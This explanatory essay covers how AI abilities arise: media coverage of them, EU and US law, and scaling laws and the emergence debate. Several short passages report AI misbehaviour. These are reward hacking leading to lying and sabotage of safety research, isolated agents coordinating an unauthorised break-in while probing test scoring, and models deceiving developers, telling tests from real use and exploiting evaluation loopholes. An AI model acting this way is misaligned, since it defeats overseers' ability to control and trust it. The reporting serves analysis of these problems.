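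Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, pointed to Google's documentation for the model, PaLM, which shows that Bengali made up 0.026% of its training text. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, so about 200 million of them were Bengali. Even if each Bengali word took four tokens, that would be about 50 million words, or 500 long novels.

Google replied that it had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or answer questions across languages. The company said the model had learned to do both on its own.

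This answer gave up the claim that the model had never learned Bengali and defended a narrower one about translation. The narrower claim is partly right, because translation was not PaLM's training objective, but PaLM's data contained translations. Google researchers Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster searched the data and published their results a month after the broadcast in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. They found more than 30 million translation pairs, covering at least 44 languages besides English. When they trained smaller models without such text, the models translated substantially worse, although the difference shrank as the models got larger.

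PaLM had examples to learn from, even though Google had not collected them for that purpose. "On its own" is accurate in the sense that nobody asked for the skill, but the phrase can wrongly suggest that the skill had no source.

A viewer who believed the broadcast might expect a model to pick up any language after a few prompts, even one that barely appears in its training data. Someone who knew about the 200 million tokens would check how much text in a language the model had been trained on before relying on the model in that language.

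### Olah at the Vatican, 2026

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented an encyclical, a formal papal letter, on artificial intelligence. Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke at the event, and the company published his speech in full as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026).

Olah repeated his view that AI models are grown, and this time he said they grow on a structure roughly modelled on the brain and on "an enormous inheritance of human thought and speech". He also spoke of the character "we choose" for a model, so his account included both the data and the developers. Later he said that his team kept finding evidence of introspection, as well as internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and other emotions, but added, "I don't know what that means".

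Several news reports opened with other parts of the event. Fortune (2026) started with the oddity of an atheist billionaire sitting beside the Pope. The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic's Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* began with Olah's argument that AI companies should not be left to oversee themselves. National Catholic Reporter emphasised cooperation between the Church and the technology industry, while OSV News emphasised Olah's request for informed critics.

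The Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena focused on what Olah's team had found inside models. It translated "introspection" as *savimonė*, which normally means self-awareness. It also reported that researchers were finding processes that the creators had not foreseen when programming the models. Olah's text doesn't contrast what developers programmed with what they found, because he was explaining that they don't program these mechanisms at all. The newspaper left out the human writing that the models learn from, which makes the processes seem to come from nowhere. It reported uncertainty about what the findings mean but attributed it to scientists worldwide, whereas Olah had spoken for himself.

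AND Magazine's *Do We Even Know What AI Is?* quotes Olah's paragraph exactly, including his admission that he doesn't know what it means. It then states that AI models "are self-aware" and "evolving and changing all the time".

Evidence of introspection suggests only that models can report on some of their internal states, and unreliably. In a 2025 experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the numerical pattern for a concept to a model's internal calculations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. The result is interesting because no text in the model's input would have given the answer away, but it doesn't show that models have the kind of self-awareness most readers would imagine. Models also don't keep evolving after they are released.

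AND Magazine also describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks, then lied about its goals and tried to sabotage safety research. The article says the model "came up with these ideas on its own". But the researchers gave the model information about ways to cheat and trained it on tasks where they knew cheating would work. They did not train it to lie or commit sabotage, so the article's description fits those behaviours better. The surprising result was that rewarding cheating also led to lying and sabotage, and the article's wording obscures this effect of training.

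### The attack on Hugging Face, 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. In August, *Fortune* called the break-in a "rogue AI attack" in a headline, and the news agency AFP reported that nearly 700 agents had coordinated it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

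AFP's headline fits these findings well, and "rogue" is fair if it means that nobody authorised the attack. But the word could mislead readers into thinking that the agents had abandoned their assignment for a plan of their own, when they still seemed to be focused on the test.

Training is a plausible explanation. If developers reward a model for high scores on many tasks, finding out how each task is scored will often help it, so training can strengthen that habit without anyone asking for it. But METR investigated what the agents did and wrote during the attack, which can't show which part of their training was responsible. A model's stated reasons can also be wrong, as Anthropic's researchers found with addition.

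The attack is no less serious if the agents were concerned with scoring, but that motive suggests a different remedy. Someone who thinks the agents rebelled might try to make them more obedient in general. METR's reading also gives people a reason to examine how developers score and reward them.

### How common is human-like language?

People remember the strangest headlines, so famous cases can't show how reporters usually write about AI. Myra Cheng and colleagues built a measure called AnthroScore (2024) that can process large collections of text. It hides the name of an AI system in a sentence and has a language model calculate which pronouns would fit the gap:

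score = log [P("he" or "she") / P("it")]

The score is zero when a human pronoun is as likely as "it", and rises as the sentence treats the system more like a person. Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to 15 years of research papers and to news articles that cited research. Scores for the papers rose steadily over the period and were highest for papers on language models. News headlines scored higher than the papers they were about. So journalists add human-like language, but the research they report on also uses more of it than it used to.

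Other researchers have counted topics and attitudes in news coverage. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017) examined 30 years of the New York Times, up to 2016, and found its coverage of AI consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though worries about losing control of AI had grown in the later years. Anton Ryazanov and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 news articles published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Coverage grew tenfold after the launch and associated AI more closely with danger. A closer reading also suggested that the human qualities writers attributed to AI had changed.

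None of these studies measures how often reporters get the origin of an ability wrong. AnthroScore might rate the accurate sentence "the model learned to translate" higher than the false sentence "engineers programmed the model to translate", so the trend towards human-like language doesn't show whether such mistakes are becoming more common.

### Does the wording change what readers think?

Critics of describing AI in human terms usually assume that it changes what people believe about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 900 people in the United States, 815 of whom remained after the study excluded those who got fewer than 7 of 9 reading questions right.

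Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. Hou and colleagues made the four main packets from published explanatory articles, some about language models and some about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. They wrote two versions of each text with the same content but different wording. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other stated that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about severe dangers from AI.

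The questions covered five subjects:

- whether the user, the developer or the AI system is most responsible when AI causes harm
- whether humans might lose control of AI
- whether AI will match or replace human workers, especially doctors and teachers
- how well testing can prevent harm
- whether AI is good or bad for society overall

The researchers also asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words, to see whether they picked up human-like language from the articles.

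To isolate the effect of wording, Hou and colleagues compared how much each group's answers changed:

effect = (after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version)

They assessed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on whether AI would equal human teachers. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on that last outcome, but one weak result among 13 could easily be chance.

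The articles about danger made participants more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times as probable if views on AI's effect on society had shifted as if they had not. Participants' answers about responsibility and the replacement of workers stayed much the same.

The result for safety testing is less certain than the one for society because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. Some of the apparent change could therefore come from the questions rather than the reading. The comparison between the human-like and plain versions avoids this problem because both groups answered the same questions, but the dangers group had no such comparison group.

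The result of the writing task is also hard to interpret. Hou and colleagues report strong evidence that people used more human-like language after reading about danger, but they give a Bayes factor of only 2.671. Elsewhere they call a higher factor, 2.893, weak evidence, so one of the numbers or labels may be a mistake.

Hou and colleagues note limits to their main result. Participants came from an online platform whose users don't match the US population in age or education. The experiment measured immediate effects in one sitting, which took 38 minutes on average, whereas people may read that AI "thinks" and "wants" things several times a week for years. A small effect could build up, or matter because so many people read the news. Two earlier experiments that Hou and colleagues cite also found no overall effect of wording on how people judged AI products, although Chen and colleagues'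 videos did change which mental capacities people thought language models had.

None of the outcomes concerned where AI's abilities come from. Two participants could both hold the developer responsible for a harm, one because she thinks the developer wrote the chatbot's rules and the other because she thinks it chose bad training data. Hou and colleagues kept the facts the same in both versions, which makes their experiment a good test of the effect of words like "think". But *60 Minutes* got a fact wrong, and calling PaLM "it" throughout would not have told viewers that the model had been trained on Bengali.

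## How do laws and official documents treat abilities that nobody specified?

Legislators have to state which systems a law covers, so they need a more careful account of where AI's behaviour comes from than headline writers do. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines AI systems in a way that separates them from ordinary software. During the negotiations, legislators also added a chapter on models that can do many more things than anyone listed in advance.

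### Which programs count as AI

*Article 3* of the act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after release, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The article mentions neither training nor rules. *Recital 12*, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the act, distinguishes AI systems from ordinary software. It says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

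That excludes a payroll program and includes a language model. The medical program MYCIN is harder to place. People wrote all of its rules, which suggests it should be excluded. But the recital also covers "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which people encode knowledge and the program draws conclusions from it, and MYCIN worked this way.

In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission gives examples from both sides of the line:

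| Example | Where its behaviour comes from | AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | Knowledge that people encoded | Yes |
| Chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by preset rules | Rules that people wrote | No |
| Spam filter trained on labelled mail | Patterns fitted to data | Yes |
| Forecast that always gives the average past price | A number calculated from data | No |
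| Language model that predicts the next token | Weights fitted to data | Yes |

The expert system and the chess program are both engineered, but the Commission counts only the expert system as AI. It excludes the chess program because the program applies predefined rules without learning from data, but the expert system does the same. So MYCIN would be an AI system, and a chess program like Deep Blue probably would not. Elsewhere the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the expert systems it counts as AI.

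The Commission also excludes some programs that fit numbers to data. Besides the average price, these include systems that speed up or approximate well-established methods such as linear and logistic regression. It suggests that many years of use may be a sign that a program is too basic to count. Graham's word-counting spam filter could be included or excluded, since it learned from labelled mail but used a very simple statistical rule.

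Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on the draft version, found no obvious logic behind the examples and criticized them for magnifying the recital's contradictions. The criticism seems fair for old or simple programs but matters much less for chatbots, which are clearly covered. The guidelines also aren't binding, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no duties under the act.

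### Objectives that nobody wrote down

Earlier drafts of the EU's AI Act defined AI in a way that assumed more human control. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) quotes the Commission's first draft, which described AI as software that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2021), which represents the member states' governments, kept human-defined objectives but required the system to work out how to achieve them "by learning, reasoning or modelling", so only the method could be left open.

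The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had used the phrase "human-defined objectives" in its definition of an AI system since 2019. In November 2023, its members replaced the phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD explained the change with the example of ChatGPT, whose objectives nobody explicitly programmed. ChatGPT acquired them partly by imitating human text and partly from reinforcement learning on human feedback. The final AI Act has almost the same wording as the OECD's new definition.

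This could confuse someone who knows that developers write a training objective. The OECD is describing what the finished system appears to aim for when people use it, which for GPT-4o included flattering them. The Commission's guidelines similarly describe implicit objectives as ones that people can deduce from a system's behaviour and that may come from its training data.

The OECD and the Commission use the same phrase but disagree about what "infer" means. For the OECD, a system infers when it computes an output from an input, for instance by passing the pixels of a picture through a network. The inputs can include rules that people wrote, so much ordinary software might qualify. The Commission says "infers how to generate outputs" refers to the phase in which people build the system. This reading is closer to the difference between training and programming, because it concerns how the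 system came to produce its outputs.

### Why "intended purpose" fits badly

The AI Act began as a product-safety law, and such laws depend on knowing what a product is for. Article 3 defines the "intended purpose" of an AI system as the use its provider intends, as stated in instructions, advertising and technical documents. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to check the software for that use and document the results, because recruitment is on the act's list of high-risk uses.

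The act even defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. If the recruitment software can also guess applicants' religion from their hobbies, that ability is not part of its performance. The act partly makes up for this by also covering "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but this leaves out misuse that nobody could foresee.

The problem is much larger with a general-purpose model. OECD's *A law for foundation models*, an essay written during the negotiations, points out that the traditional approach worked well for toasters and toys. But a foundation model, a large model that other companies adapt for their own products, could serve countless purposes, many of which its developers did not foresee. The essay argues that the 2021 draft could not cover such models at all. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*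 asks who should be responsible when someone uses ChatGPT or a similar system for a high-risk task.

Under the 2021 draft, whoever gave the model a purpose would probably have been responsible for it. A small firm that turned GPT-4 into a recruitment tool would have been responsible for OpenAI's choices of data and design, even though it couldn't inspect them. OpenAI would have had no duties for the underlying model.

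### How the chapter on general-purpose models was added

Governments and members of the European Parliament tried to fix this in different ways. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the Czech presidency of the Council proposed that general-purpose AI with high-risk uses should meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. In June 2023 the Parliament instead proposed duties for every foundation model, whatever its use, including identifying foreseeable risks and testing the model before release. Germany, France and Italy then rejected tighter rules for foundation models, and the talks stalled on 10 November (Bareis, 2023).

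The Spanish presidency offered a compromise on 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on models with "systemic risk". The draft's stated reason for singling out the most capable models was that their outputs "may not be known and understood" when developers release them. That sentence was probably the draft's plainest acknowledgement that developers don't specify everything a model does, but the definitions in *Article 3* no longer contain it.

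Another change of wording, in the opposite direction, removed the reference to design. The Parliament had described a foundation model as one that "is designed for generality of output", as Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* reports. The final act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, so a model can qualify whether or not anyone designed it to be general.

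Legislators still needed a way to pick out the most capable models. They defined "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the models improve. They also presumed that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (10^26 in the November draft). A company knows the amount of computing before it tests anything, but that amount is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and the company can try to show that its model is an exception.

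The chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Most of the rules for high-risk uses were due a year later, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the act to postpone them. So the part of the act that doesn't depend on intended purpose applied first.

### Source code

Some proposals to regulate algorithms have relied on source code to explain why a system behaves as it does. In 2017, New York City Council member James Vacca introduced a bill that would have required city agencies to publish the source code of systems they used to target services, impose penalties or direct the police. The council eventually passed a law that set up a task force instead.

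Publishing the code of a rule-based program could reveal a good deal, but a language model's code would reveal the training loop and the architecture, which are much the same whether the model ends up polite or rude. Someone would also need the weights, and reading those would not explain the behaviour either. Vacca's bill would also have let people submit their own data and see the result, which would work for a trained system because it tests the system's behaviour.

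The AI Act makes source code a last resort. An authority checking a high-risk system can demand the code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has either exhausted tests and audits based on data and documents or found them insufficient. This sequence makes sense for trained systems, though legislators may have chosen it mainly to protect trade secrets.

### Learning after release

No official text on the definition says that every AI system keeps learning after release. *Article 3* says only that a system "may" adapt, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that this is optional. The OECD's examples of systems that do adapt include recommendation systems and voice recognition that adjusts to a user's voice.

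But the Commission comes close to the mistake when it explains why some simple systems are not AI. Its reasons include their limited ability to "adjust autonomously their output" and the fact that their automatic adjustments only speed up calculations and do not change how they make decisions "in an intelligent way". A released language model normally has fixed weights, so it doesn't adjust how it makes decisions either. If officials applied this reasoning strictly, they would exclude systems that the same guidelines plainly include.

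### Safety training as a removable filter

The idea that safety training is a filter on top of a neutral model is harder to find in official documents. The closest example, though not a clear one, is probably Donald Trump's executive order of July 2025 on "woke AI". It requires the language models that US agencies buy to be neutral and tells developers not to intentionally encode ideological judgements in their outputs. This fits the idea that a model would be neutral if developers left it alone, but the order doesn't claim that such a model exists, and its wording could equally apply to choices about training data.

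The Generative AI Profile, published in 2024 by the US standards agency NIST, avoids the mistake. Lin credits it with distinguishing between pretrained, adapted and deployed systems and with recommending that organisations document fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

The Commission also treats later training as a change to the model itself, but it measures the change by computing power. Under its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible as a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The retraining that reduced DeepSeek-R1's refusals would have needed far less, so a company could greatly change a model's behaviour without reaching the threshold.

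The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs for a large group of governments, gives officials a better account of training. Its interim edition, in May 2024, explained that developers set up a training process that produces a general-purpose model, rather than programming the model in the traditional sense. The February 2026 edition describes the stages of development, from pretraining and post-training to building a system around the model. Readers who understand these stages should be less likely to expect the source code to contain the model's abilities, or to think of post-training as a filter.

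### Six misconceptions in publishers' policies

Lin's 2026 paper is the most direct attempt to find folk theories in official rules. He lists six misconceptions:

1. Language models are just autocomplete.
2. They give the average of the internet.
3. They only memorise their training data.
4. They remember everything about a user, or nothing.
5. Safety training is a removable filter.
6. They think like humans, or understand nothing at all.

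Lin thinks each contains some truth but blurs a distinction, as the first does between how developers trained a model and what a finished product can do. He cites GeneGPT, a system whose language model still predicts tokens but can also query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Lin then applied the list to the AI policies of the publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science and the American Psychological Association, as they stood on 1 April 2026. He found language matching every misconception except the removable filter. The policies contain little about fine-tuning, which left little room for errors about it.

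His analysis is one author's reading of selected passages, and he states that the paper has no underlying data. Nobody else coded the passages to check his conclusions. SAGE also publishes the journals of the Association for Psychological Science, so the two policies' shared wording is probably not independent evidence.

SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both state that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this is a sweeping claim about minds, when a publisher only needs to know how reliably a model does a particular task. This is one of his more convincing objections, because the policies present the claim as fact and authors can't check it.

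Lin's reading of the American Psychological Association's policy is less convincing. The policy warns authors that "the organization which runs the generative AI will likely have access" to what they enter. Lin thinks this confuses a model's weights with the logs and databases around it, but the warning doesn't mention weights or claim that the model will remember anything. When an author pastes a confidential manuscript into an ordinary chatbot, the text goes to the company's servers. If she runs a model on her own computer, she is the one running it, so the warning is still true. Lin is right that companies differ in what they store and who can see it, and a longer policy could explain this, but leaving it out doesn't show that the policy relies on a folk theory.

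It is also unclear how much authors would change what they do if the wording were better. Lin cites an analysis that found that about 70% of journals had AI policies, but that AI-assisted writing rose at similar rates in journals with and without them.

### Who is liable when nobody specified the behaviour?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, a version of an argument companies might make that they can't be responsible for something they never programmed. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal didn't need to decide whether the mistake came from a written script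 or from training.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses unexpected behaviour more directly. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts judging this have to consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The directive's recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

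The word "any" means that the directive applies whether or not an AI system keeps learning, and a model with fixed weights can still be defective.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to explain medicine leaflets, but it turns out to recommend doses too, and a user is injured after following a dangerous recommendation. The company cannot escape liability by showing that it never asked for this ability. It may have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict that defence. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a company that skipped an obvious test can't rely on its own ignorance. Courts will still have to decide how hard a company should have looked.

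The claimant may also struggle to show what went wrong inside the model. The directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It also lets them presume that a product was defective if the claimant has shown that a defect was likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This helps people who couldn't identify a faulty part even if the company gave them all the model's weights.

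US law varies by state and usually requires more from the claimant. Under the influential *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a product has a defective design if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced its foreseeable risks and without it the product was not reasonably safe. Claimants must therefore propose a better design for something that nobody designed in detail. They could propose different training data or rewards, but might need expensive experiments to show that the product would have been safer. It is easier to propose a change to the engineered parts, such as an age check or a filter.

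That may be why such parts were prominent in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case that a mother brought after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims about defects in the company's chatbot app, including its failure to confirm users' ages, but distinguished these from claims about the ideas and expressions in the chatbot's replies. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case didn't determine how a court would treat a harmful tendency that came from training alone.

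### Rules that require developers to look

Liability applies after someone has been harmed. Other rules respond more directly to abilities that nobody specified by requiring developers to find out what a model can do.

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The European Commission explains that these providers also have to consider a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents, and that a model's use of tools can help determine whether it belongs in this category. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. The code calls for tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. Open-ended testing is an unusual request in a safety rule because it doesn't define what counts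 as a failure.

Under the code, developers should also try hard enough to bring out a model's abilities, taking into account the tools and methods that a malicious user might have. GeneGPT shows why this matters, since someone who had tested only its underlying model would have concluded that the model was poor at genomics.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers more choice over which tests to run than EU law does. The act was amended to be close to California's SB 53, and it now requires large developers to publish how they assess whether their models have capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer that publishes weak tests may hurt its reputation, but in the EU a regulator can also object that the tests fall short of the state of the art.

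SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and includes an unusually specific rule about behaviour that nobody asked for. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this significantly increases the risk of a catastrophe. The rule doesn't apply to deception during a test designed to produce it, so developers can look for such behaviour without having to report every case they find.

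All these rules depend on tests that show what a model will do once people are using it. The International AI Safety Report warned in February 2026 that such testing was becoming harder because models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer could therefore run every required test and still miss a dangerous ability.

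## How predictable are the abilities that training produces?

Regulators ask for tests because nobody can infer a model's abilities from its design. They would need fewer tests if developers could forecast those abilities before training the model. Developers can forecast a model's loss very accurately, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, but it is much harder to predict from the loss which tasks the model will be able to do.

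### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Researchers fit it to models they have already trained and use it to predict larger ones. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used form, which comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from results. The first term, e, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since no one can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grows.

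Hoffmann and colleagues estimated e at 1.69, a at 406.4, b at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Other researchers later refitted the constants and got somewhat different values. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. Training the two models took a similar amount of computing, and the formula correctly predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla.

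Curves like this have held as scale grew more than ten-million-fold. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) says the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much computation.

But a loss of 1.937 means only that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.144, compared with 0.136 for a loss of 1.993. No one could tell from those numbers whether either model can translate Bengali or find a flaw in a web server. The loss is an average over all the text, and very little of the text depends on any one skill. If one token in a million is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0 as it learns arithmetic, its average loss falls by only 0.000005.

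### The sudden jumps of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing on a test, but models past a certain size scored well above chance. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from small models.

Three-digit addition is a typical example. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) report scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The rise looks abrupt partly because there was no model between the last two, which differ in size by a factor of 13.

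OpenAI's researchers mistook a problem of scale for a problem of design on a test called Word in Context, in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it was given one example. The researchers suspected that this was because GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that could use the text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change when it had 540 billion weights, though a version with 62 billion had not.

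Some techniques also seemed useless until models were big enough. Having models write out their reasoning before answering a maths problem helped only once they had around 100 billion weights. Training on written instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved models with about 100 billion. A developer who had tried either technique on a small model might reasonably have dropped it.

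Wei and colleagues did not claim that each ability appears at a fixed model size. Better data could lower the size needed, and another group soon got much smaller models of a different design to follow instructions.

### Was it the measure?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the answer counts only if every step is right, and the chance of getting each step right doesn't depend on the others. The chance of a correct answer is then the per-step accuracy multiplied by itself ten times:

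| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of 10 | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises gently, while most of the improvement in the last column comes after the model gets 80% of steps right. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden. A model that solves 0.1% of problems has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-problem test, so researchers would probably record the ability as absent.

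Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 and related models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, from all-or-nothing to the number of digits that would need correcting. The sudden jump in performance as models got larger then became a smooth improvement. When they went back to all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

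Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that people had reported there appeared under just two measures. One requires the output to match the right answer exactly. The other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model rates the right option highest and nothing otherwise, so a tiny change in probability can turn a zero into a one. These are also among the collection's most widely used measures, which makes the 92% a little less impressive. But by picking a suitably sharp measure, they also made jumps appear in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any.

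They admit that the steps in a real answer aren't independent. If a model either knows a method and gets every step right, or doesn't know it and gets every step wrong, 80% accuracy per step can mean 80% accuracy on whole answers, with no steep curve. Their formula matched the general shape of the results, and they didn't claim a closer fit.

All-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to measure what people care about. People who ask for a sum usually need every digit to be correct, and a break-in that takes ten steps fails if any step fails. Performance scored this way does rise sharply, so Stanford HAI went too far in presenting the paper as a reason to stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper does show that someone could have predicted the rise if they had measured accuracy on each step and known how many steps the task takes.

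### Replies to Schaeffer

Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection a year earlier. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores stayed flat. They still thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues made a more technical reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). One of Schaeffer's smooth measures was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so a lower score is better. Suppose two models give the same probabilities for every four-option question, whatever it asks. The first puts all its probability on option A, so it scores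 0 when A is right and 2 when it isn't, which averages 1.5 if A is right a quarter of the time. The second gives every option 0.25 and scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 each time, half the first model's average, though it is no better at picking out the right answer. A smooth improvement in the Brier score could therefore come partly from models learning to spread their probability across the options.

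Du and colleagues plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size and found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell to a certain point. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". They proposed calling an ability emergent if it is absent in models with a higher loss and present in models with a lower one. Since scaling laws predict the loss, this would help forecasters a good deal, but only after some model has passed the tipping point, because its location is unknown until then.

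A theory by Eric Michaud and colleagues could reconcile the two sides. According to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), they proposed that a network learns separate skills one at a time, starting with those its data calls for most often. If a thousand skills each switched on at a different network size, a test of any one skill would show a jump, while the average over all of them would rise smoothly. On this view, we can't tell from a smooth loss curve whether individual skills arrived suddenly.

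Sheng Lu and colleagues argued instead in 2024 that the supposedly separate abilities mostly come from one general ability, in-context learning, which means using examples in the prompt to work out what to do. Larger models are better at this, and they combine it with memory and knowledge of language. This explanation makes the long list of emergent abilities less mysterious, but developers can't use it to predict which tasks the next model will be able to pick up from examples.

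As of October 2026, researchers had not settled how predictable these abilities are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as ones that "appear suddenly" but adds that other researchers dispute whether the change is sudden.

### Is "emergence" the right word?

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides have been arguing about the wrong thing. In physics, a property is emergent if a simpler description of the whole lets people ignore the details of the parts. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows without tracking molecules. A sudden jump in ability is neither necessary for this kind of emergence nor enough to establish it. They point out that a program may do nothing until someone adds the last piece of code and then work perfectly, which nobody would call emergence.

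They also distinguish two kinds of system. Complicated behaviour in a fluid comes from simple, nearly identical parts. In a language model or an animal, much of the complexity came from outside, and learning or evolution has adjusted each part individually. (This is also why training only partly fitted Chi's emergent category.) For the second kind, they say, test scores can never establish emergence, and researchers have to look inside the system for a new, simpler structure that produces the behaviour.

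Krakauer and colleagues' best candidate in language models is OthelloGPT, a small model that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal picture of the board. But a later study described what it had learned as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the model used the picture to choose its moves.

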